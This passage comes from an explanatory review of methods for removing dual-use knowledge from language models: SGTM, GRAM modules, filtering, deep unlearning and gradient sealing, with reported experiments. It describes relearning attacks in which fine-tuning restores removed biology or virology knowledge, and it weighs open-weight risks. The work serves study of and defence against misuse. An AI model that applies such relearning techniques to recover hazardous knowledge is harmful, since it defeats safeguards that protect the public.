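| Kind of text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
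|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All | Removable weights only |
| Labelled as safe | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. The model can still work because it was trained to process safe text without them. Cloud and colleagues' version interrupts the backward signal partway, which distorts the updates to other weights and still lets target text change some of the general ones. SGTM calculates every update normally and then discards the disallowed ones.

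Shilov and colleagues first trained models of up to 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. To imitate a classifier that misses some of its targets, they left part of the Spanish unlabelled, which meant that it could change any weight. Most of what the model learned from it still ended up in the removable weights:

1. The labelled Spanish makes the removable weights good at predicting Spanish.
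2. When an unlabelled Spanish story arrives, all the weights take part, and the removable ones already supply much of the prediction.
3. The general weights have fewer errors left to correct, so they learn little Spanish.
4. The removable weights are active on the story, so it trains them further and makes the same thing more likely next time.

The measurements mostly fit this account. In a trained model, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the removable weights than English text did, relative to the size of those weights. But both languages produced gradients of similar size in the general weights, which would not be expected from this account alone. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

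They express the result as leakage. This is the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to learn as much Spanish as the general weights learned from the unlabelled text, divided by the amount of unlabelled text. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the largest model trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens without masking. After the deletion, its knowledge of Spanish matched that of an ordinary model whose training included 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a leakage of 0.7%. If the labelled Spanish had been filtered out instead, all 144 million unlabelled tokens would still have trained the whole model. Leakage in the largest model stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

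### What SGTM costs in neighbouring knowledge

Two languages are easy to tell apart, so Shilov and colleagues also tried removing biology, which has a less distinct boundary. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and identified biology articles using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. They compared SGTM with a narrow filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment.

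The table gives the loss of knowledge as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means the model predicts those articles as well as an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute.

| Method | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | Penalty on culture, geography and history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 7 | −10 |
| Broad filter | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 38 | 5 |

The filters had negative penalties on general subjects because the training steps saved by filtering went to other articles. The penalty on biology was 95–96% for the filters and 99% for SGTM.

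SGTM therefore removed the most biology, but it harmed performance on related subjects over five times as much as the narrow filter did. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM has the better tradeoff because it retained less biology at any given level of performance on related subjects. However, that comparison uses unfinished models from earlier in training, when the filtered models were also worse at everything. A developer choosing among the finished models would have to weigh SGTM's more thorough removal against the narrow filter's much smaller damage. Some damage is probably unavoidable, since training on text about cells also helps a model predict text about medicine.

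For the relearning attack, Shilov and colleagues trained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Narrow filter | 325 | 85 |
| Broad filter | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker had to supply two-thirds as much to restore the knowledge after SGTM, and less than a tenth as much after RMU. SGTM may resist relearning partly because it produces a slightly weaker model overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge, it took about as long to relearn biology as the narrowly filtered model. Its biology knowledge returned faster at first,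 which they take as a sign that some of the removal was shallow.

Strictly confining knowledge to the removable weights also makes the model learn it poorly. The standard SGTM model had an 85% penalty on biology even before deletion, so a developer couldn't offer it to biologists as the full version. A looser variant, which let biology text also change the word embeddings and some of the general weights in each layer, had a 30% penalty before deletion and 88% after. It was much better at biology than the standard model before deletion, but it kept somewhat more of that knowledge afterward.

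### GRAM's removable modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) extend confinement to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed the method at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They wanted a single training run to replace several filtered models, so that a vetted biosecurity laboratory could use a version with knowledge of virology while everyone else used one without it.

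GRAM adds small groups of neurons, called modules, to every layer of the network, with one module per layer for each subject. The layer's output is

h′ = C(h) + m₁M₁(h) + m₂M₂(h) + …,

where h is the input, C is the layer's ordinary block of neurons, Mᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The rules for training depend on the text:

- **General text** always trains the general weights. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is also switched on and trained, so that the model works equally well on general text whichever modules are present.
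- **Text on a dual-use subject** switches on the general weights and that subject's module. It always trains the module, and it trains the general weights with a probability that the developer sets.

In the main experiment, dual-use text changed the general weights half the time. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler description, in which dual-use text never changes them.

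Roland and colleagues score each model by its compute ratio. If a model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training, its ratio on virology is 0.6. A perfect model would score at least 1 on all the knowledge it should have and 0 on everything else.

The first experiment trained small models on children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had modules. The table compares GRAM with three alternatives, including LoRA, which trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a separate adapter on each removed topic. The attack trained each model for 75 steps on 128 stories from each removed topic.

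| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum-entropy unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering on all four scores, and it took one training run where filtering took five. A model trained without any stories about aliens still reached a ratio of about 0.78 on such stories, because most of their words appear in any children's story. A ratio well above zero can therefore occur even when removal is complete. Maximum-entropy unlearning removed less knowledge than the other methods, and the attack restored nearly all of what it had removed.

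### Four dual-use subjects

The main experiment trained models with 800 million weights on real text. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four dual-use subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each contributed about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

GRAM again did about as well as filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, and so did LoRA. Roland and colleagues then attacked each model by training it on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and recorded the best result. GRAM, LoRA and filtering all resisted the attack, but maximum-entropy unlearning lost most of its effect. The attack used less than 1% as much text as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that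 an attacker with more text would partly succeed even against filtering.

GRAM did better than LoRA at combining subjects. With all four modules on, the GRAM model predicted virology text as well as it did with only the virology module on, even though it had never trained with all four on. Combining the LoRA adapters made the model worse in every subject. Four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each.

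GRAM also worked much better than the other methods when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data of a 400-million-weight model and let all the modules learn from the unlabelled part. With the modules deleted, GRAM's ratio on the dual-use subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the other two. Absorption probably explains the difference, though Roland and colleagues haven't tested this directly. They also had to shrink the modules to make GRAM work well in this setting.

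The hidden labels were spread evenly over each subject, which makes for an easier test than real labeling errors would. A classifier mostly misses text that doesn't look like its target, and such text may also be less likely to activate the target's module. In a post accompanying the paper, Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question.

### Does separation improve with scale?

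Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with the training data growing in proportion. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the gap between kept and removed subjects widened, and the attack recovered less of the removed knowledge.

The gap plausibly widens for filtering as well as for GRAM. A small model improves in cybersecurity largely by learning ordinary English, which it can pick up from general text. A large model has already learned English, so more of its progress depends on cybersecurity papers, and leaving them out reduces that progress more.

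The trend in resistance is less impressive, because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. Based on the proportions Roland and colleagues report, the smallest model was trained on about 2.4 million tokens on each dual-use subject. The attacker's half-million tokens equaled more than a fifth of that amount, but about 0.2% of the amount for the largest model. Roland and colleagues expected recovery to fall for this reason. Scaling the attack with the model would show whether larger models are harder to retrain in proportion to their size.

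The ratios also compare each model with an ordinary one of the same size. The post acknowledges that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms, which is what matters to an attacker. The results for the two largest sizes come from single runs. The 5-billion-weight model did unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues attribute to changing how they combined updates without readjusting how often the model saw dual-use text.

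### What the developer must decide in advance

All these methods require the developer to choose the target before an expensive training run. If a new danger is discovered afterwards, the finished model has no module for it. The developer would have to train again, distil the model into a new one, or fall back on an ordinary edit.

Someone must also label the data, and better protection usually means removing more harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of its targets, its precision is only 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Confinement makes missed documents less serious, but it doesn't help with harmless documents mislabelled as hazardous, because their contents go into the module and are lost when it is removed.

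Developers also have to decide where to put borderline text, such as a paper on how a virus evades antibodies, which could help to design a vaccine or a weapon. If they put it in the module, ordinary users lose access to it, but if they leave it in the general data, every version of the model learns it. GRAM's experiments avoided this decision by treating virology papers as a single subject. The general web text must have contained some introductory virology, but Roland and colleagues didn't score that knowledge separately, so their results don't show how well the model kept the knowledge closest to the target.

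A company that controls access to its model can reduce this problem by switching modules on for particular users, so a vaccine laboratory can have the whole virology module. This doesn't help with open weights, because the developer has to delete the module before publishing them, and every user then loses the harmless virology along with the rest.

Roland and colleagues scored GRAM only on how well it predicts the next word. This measure usually tracks practical ability, but a model could become much worse at predicting virology papers and still answer the few questions that matter to an attacker. Shilov and colleagues used a similar measure because their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. No one on the GRAM project has established how well the separation would survive instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

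Anthropic says that it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure that it ever will.

### Do these methods refute the strong claim?

*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that a network can lack hazardous knowledge, resist relearning it, and remain generally capable, at least for a model of moderate ability and an attacker who fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens. But a filtered model is a kind of oracle, trained without the hazardous data from the start, so its success doesn't settle the strong claim about editing the weights of a finished model.

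A milder tradeoff also remains within GRAM. Roland and colleagues varied how often text on the four story topics could change the general weights, from never to always:

| How often topic text changes the general weights | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

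Sharing improved the model's knowledge of everything, including the topics it was supposed to lose. The strong claim implies this effect, since what the model learns from one kind of text helps with another, and keeping them apart gives up that help. The harm was moderate here, as strict separation worsened results on general text by 0.07, far less than most lasting edits have. Cloud and colleagues had similarly expected gradient routing to make the tradeoff more efficient but not to avoid it.

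So these methods mostly move the choice to an earlier stage, when the developer decides which texts count as hazardous. That decision made a large difference in the Wikipedia experiment. When only the biology articles were removed, performance on related subjects fell by 7%. When the related articles were removed too, it fell by 67%, with hardly any further loss of biology. Choosing the texts carefully can therefore preserve most neighbouring knowledge, at least when the subjects are as distinct as biology and medicine. Hazardous and ordinary virology are much closer together, and some of what they share may be inseparable by any method. None of these experiments put hazardous virology in a module, left ordinary virology in the general weights, and scored the two separately.

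## What limits would remain even with a perfect removal method?

A perfect removal method would turn a finished model into an exact match for its oracle, the model that training would have produced without the target data. An attacker would find no target knowledge left to recover, but could still teach it to the model from scratch, as fast as the oracle could learn it.

Fine-tuning can quickly teach a model the knowledge that was removed. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 180 of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They then fine-tuned these models, as an attacker would, on 200 questions and answers about the other 20. After five passes, Qwen3.5-9B scored 90.9% on extraction strength, the share of each answer, counted back from its end, that a model predicts without a mistake. A perfectly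 unlearned model would have done just as well, because these models had never been trained on the 20 authors before the attack. Smaller Qwen models scored far lower, but the attack on the smallest used a tenth of the learning rate, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of size.

An oracle is a model trained without the removed material, and how quickly it can learn that material also depends on what else it was trained on. A model that has learned ordinary virology already has the vocabulary and basic mechanisms, so it has less to learn from a text on the hazardous part. The measured effect is small so far. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model trained without biology learned it only slightly faster than one trained without biology or the related subjects.

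Complete removal can therefore make a model no more robust than one that never saw the material, as Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) also argue in *UnUnlearning*. Making the target harder to learn than it would be for such a model is a different goal, which TAR already pursues to some extent. It requires interfering with learning itself, which may also impair learning of nearby subjects.

### Removing 7 × 8

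A second problem with the oracle is that it can sometimes infer the removed knowledge. Suppose a developer wants to remove the result 7 × 8 = 56 from a model but keep multiplication. The oracle is a model trained on text that never states this result. It can still work out the answer, because it has learned that 7 × 7 = 49 and that one more seven adds seven. A removal that is complete by the oracle standard would therefore leave the model able to answer 7 × 8.

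The developer could also insist that the model never arrive at 56 for 7 × 8. Then it must also fail on 8 × 7 and on the number of chairs in seven rows of eight. It must fail on 70 × 8 too, because dropping the zero from 560 gives 56. The usual written method uses 7 × 8 as a step in 644 of the 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, about 8%. The model would have to get these wrong or reach them by a method that reveals the missing result. The developer can selectively remove only the memorised answer, and the model could still calculate it.

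*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines this stricter goal for facts. An edit deeply unlearns a fact if nobody can use a given set of rules to deduce it from the facts the model still knows. An edit that removes the fact but leaves it deducible is superficial.

For example, a model may have learned that Ana is Ben's mother, that Carl is Ana's husband, and that Carl is Ben's father. If it can also apply the rule that a mother's husband is the father, it can still infer the last fact after deletion unless the developer also deletes one of the other two. Deleting either is enough, so the developer has to choose which harmless fact to give up. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a target back to its supporting premises and choosing which of them to remove.

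This loss would occur even if every fact had its own weights, because it comes from what the facts imply. The linear condition for a conflict, by contrast, concerns how a network stores the facts.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found such chains in an unlearned model. The edit had greatly increased the model's uncertainty about whether the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto, raising the entropy of its answer from 0.41 to 1.21. But the model still assigned fairly high confidence to the claims that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties and that this second company owns Brookfield Place. Another of the paper's examples is weaker because it infers that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County from the fact that a neighbouring town is, although neighbouring towns can lie in different counties. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests a wider range of inferences,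 including some that replace a name with an alias or an equivalent description.

### Facts, domains and skills

An isolated fact, such as a private person's date of birth, does not follow from anything else the model knows, so a method could in principle remove it completely without damaging the model's other knowledge or abilities. The oracle limit hardly matters either, because an attacker must already have the date to teach it to the model. Barez and colleagues consider deleting specific, identifiable data to comply with privacy law the most viable use of unlearning.

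In a domain such as virology, general principles allow a model to work out some of what a developer might remove, but many experimental results don't follow from them. Selective removal could mean deleting those results and keeping the principles, but the principles would then help the model guess at the missing results and relearn them quickly. An attacker also has more to gain from restoring domain knowledge than from restoring a birthday, because a retrained model might connect and explain documents that the attacker can't follow. Barez and colleagues add that a model that has lost one chemical synthesis might reach a harmful product by another pathway.

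When a skill is made up of ordinary abilities, a model can infer nearly all of it from the knowledge it retains. Writing a fraudulent email takes the same command of tone and persuasion as writing an honest one, so an oracle that had never read a fraudulent email could probably still write one. A developer could remove specialist knowledge, such as which pretexts tend to work, or weaken the model's tendency to comply, but going further would damage ordinary writing. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering does less against harmful tendencies than against scientific knowledge.

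Many real targets combine all three. Breaking into a computer network, for example, may require a particular password, knowledge of common software flaws, and the ability to read code, which programmers want a model to have.

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer who removes the concept of a tiger has to keep "big" and "striped" because the concept of a zebra depends on them. A user can then describe a tiger in the prompt without naming it, and the model can reason about it as before. They make the same argument about a model that knows chemistry but was never exposed to the word "bomb".

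### Closely related examples

Some closely related concepts share features even though neither implies the other. Cheng, Li and colleagues studied this problem, mainly in image classifiers, in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026). They trained a network to sort pictures of 100 types of object into 20 broad classes. The network then had to stop recognising aquarium fish as fish while still recognising four other types of fish. They scored those four separately from the 95 unrelated types.

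The method has two stages. The first raises the network's error on aquarium fish while holding its error on the unrelated types at the original level. This also worsens the network's performance on the other fish, so the second stage retrains it on them, using only the part of each update that should leave the average error on aquarium fish and on the unrelated types unchanged.

An average is a poor safeguard, though. If two aquarium fish each have an error of 5, an update could change the errors to 0 and 10. The average would still be 5, but the network would recognise the first fish again. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is computed by sorting the errors before and after the update and comparing them pair by pair. In this example the distance is 5, so the penalty would discourage the change.

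The table gives accuracy on new pictures, with three earlier methods for comparison.

| Method | Aquarium fish (%) | Other fish (%) | Unrelated types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| Munba | 31.7 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| Two-stage method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

DELETE left the network almost unable to recognise fish, but its average accuracy over all 99 retained types fell by only about six points. The two-stage method reduced accuracy on the other fish by less than two points. Without the Wasserstein penalty, accuracy on those fish was even higher, at 87.0%, but the network still recognised 14.3% of aquarium fish, so there was some tradeoff between removing aquarium fish and retaining the others.

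The side effects were larger in two other experiments. In one, a text classifier had learned to label every sentence about LGBTQ people as harmless. Correcting this for the toxic sentences lowered accuracy on the harmless ones from 95.5% to 85.9%. In the other, a face classifier had to stop placing unsmiling women who were neither young nor wearing glasses in their usual class. Accuracy on the remaining unsmiling women fell from 89.9% to 75.1%, and the classifier still placed 25.5% of the target faces in the old class. These targets seem harder to separate from their neighbours than aquarium fish are from sharks, though the networks and data also differed.

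Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the target and don't try to match an oracle. A network that had never seen aquarium fish would probably still call many of them fish, because they look like fish. An accuracy of 2.3% therefore indicates a learned exception, like a model that can multiply everything except 7 and 8. Such an exception might be easy to reverse, but the main experiments don't test this with a relearning attack.

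### Facts learned in the same paragraph

A person's profession doesn't imply their date of birth, but a biography will often mention both in one sentence. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether this makes the facts harder to separate later. They fine-tuned language models on 862 facts about 100 invented people and then tried to remove 100 of the facts, chosen at random. The facts were the same in every version of the training text, but their arrangement differed:

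- Each fact had its own separate text, in three wordings.
- One paragraph about each person wove the facts together, also in three wordings.
- One paragraph about each person gave every fact its own sentence.

In a further test on the woven paragraphs, Wu and colleagues removed everything about ten people, so that no paragraph contained both target and retained facts.

They removed facts by gradient ascent or by task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to memorise the forget set, then subtracts the weight change from the original model. At each strength of removal, they measured what share was left of the target knowledge and of the knowledge meant to be retained, and they summarised the resulting curve by the area under it. A score of 0.5 means that both disappear at the same rate, and higher scores mean more selective removal.

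| Training text and target | Llama2-7B, gradient ascent | Llama2-7B, task vector | Gemma2-2B, gradient ascent | Gemma2-2B, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate texts, scattered facts | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Woven paragraphs, scattered facts | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Woven paragraphs, whole people | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| One sentence per fact, scattered facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

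When the text wove the facts together, removal was hardly selective. Giving each fact its own sentence restored most of the selectivity, even when the facts shared a paragraph. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on woven paragraphs may attach everything about a person to the representation of the person's name. The effect was less consistent on a version of TOFU, where gradient ascent still scored 0.58 on woven text.

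The facts and their logical relations were the same throughout, so the difficulty must have come from how the models had learned them. A perfect removal method would overcome this difficulty, and an oracle never faces it. It still matters for current methods, because most natural text presents facts together. Wu and colleagues propose writing training text so that facts someone may later want removed appear separately from the rest. This is easier for a company preparing a small fine-tuning set than for one training on the web. The experiments used fine-tuned facts and simple removal methods, so the size of the effect may differ for knowledge from pretraining.

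### Making a model hard to teach

Li, Wang and colleagues try to go beyond the oracle limit. Their method, gradient-sealed unlearning (GSU), prepares a model before release so that later training on a forbidden subject has less effect. It relies on the gates in the model's MLP layers. A gate turns an input u into u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and the slope of this function scales the training signal that reaches the gate's weights. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, but its magnitude is only about 0.05 at u = −4 and 0.001 at u = −9. Training therefore changes a gate's weights very little when its input is very negative.

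GSU works in three steps:

1. Briefly train a disposable copy of the model on sample texts from the forbidden subject, and record which gates' inputs rise.
2. Select the gates that respond most, for example 5% of those in each of four layers.
3. Return to the original model and train it to answer the sample questions badly and to keep its other abilities, with a penalty whenever a selected gate's input on forbidden text rises above a negative threshold.

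Li, Wang and colleagues tested GSU on the models that had never seen the 20 authors. In one version, the developer's samples were the exact questions and answers the attacker would use, and in the other they were different facts about the same authors. The table shows extraction strength after five passes of the attack.

| Model | No defence (%) | GSU, different facts (%) | GSU, same facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
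| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

In the realistic case, where the facts differ, GSU gave modest protection on four models and none on the other two, including the one that learned most. It did much better when the developer had the attacker's own text, but plain NPO came close to it in that case on most models. For example, NPO scored 8.5% on the smallest Llama model. It was far behind only on Qwen3.5-9B, at 66.7%. The results come from single runs.

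The Qwen3.5-2B results cast doubt on whether GSU slowed learning at all. Before the attack, the unprotected model already scored 6.0%, presumably because it could guess the ends of some answers. GSU had lowered this to 3.4%, below what a model that simply didn't know the answers would score. Ten passes of the attack then added 2.0 points to the GSU model's score and 0.9 to the unprotected model's. The GSU model still scored lower because it had started lower, and Li, Wang and colleagues accept that the comparison doesn't establish slower learning. The attack also undid about 70% of GSU's reduction in the average slope of the selected gates.

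GSU interfered little with permitted learning in these tests. After two passes of fine-tuning on economics, three GSU models were within 0.005 of the unprotected models' loss and within half a percentage point of their accuracy on economics questions. On Qwen3.5-2B, GSU also kept an advantage when the attack followed the economics training, with a final extraction strength of 5.1% compared with 6.5%.

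But economics has little in common with the lives of invented authors. Text about the 180 permitted authors is much closer to the forbidden material, and on that text the average slope of the selected gates fell by 11%, about half as much as on text about the forbidden authors. This suggests that sealing affects neighbouring subjects, although the measurement covers only a small part of the network and doesn't show how fast the model would learn about new permitted authors. Hazardous and ordinary virology probably use many of the same gates, so if a vaccine laboratory fine-tuned a sealed model on its own papers, the model might learn them poorly. A test of the method's selectivity would have to measure how well sealed models learn neighbouring subjects.

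### Models that search, reason and keep learning

A common objection to removal is that capable models can regain removed knowledge. They can read it in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did, or look it up online. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may also reconstruct a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge.

This problem gets worse as models improve, because whether a removal counts as deep unlearning depends on the rules of inference, R. A model that reasons better has, in effect, a larger R and can deduce more from the same facts. An edit could therefore be deep for a model that answers immediately but superficial for the same model when it can write out its reasoning at length.

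Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning needs filters that check prompts and replies. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, because the danger of a request can depend on its context. A refusal can also help an attacker by revealing which recipes are dangerous.

A model might still rebuild removed knowledge from material in its prompt, but this takes work. A discussion published with Roland and colleagues' post on GRAM considers a model that derives dangerous instructions from a huge amount of virology in its prompt. The model would have to process perhaps millions of tokens, which takes more computation than recalling what it already knows. A developer that runs the model itself can also monitor the prompt and intervene before the model reaches the dangerous step.

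The strength of this reply depends on what is removed. A stranger's date of birth can't be worked out by reasoning, so removing it forces an attacker to find it elsewhere. If knowledge of a scientific field is removed, an attacker has to find the right papers, judge which to trust, and notice when the model has filled a gap wrongly, which takes some of the expertise that an intact model would have supplied. Removing a skill made up of ordinary abilities adds little difficulty, because there is little to rebuild.

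After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer monitor anyone's prompts, and only one person has to rebuild the removed knowledge. An attacker who has gathered the texts and retrained the model can share the result, so later users need neither the texts nor the expertise. A model that keeps learning presents a similar problem, since it might rebuild the knowledge once and then retain it.

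Neither the objection nor the reply establishes how much difficulty remains. A trial could measure this by giving people with different levels of training a harmless but difficult laboratory task. Some would use an ordinary model and others a model without the relevant knowledge, and both groups could search the web.
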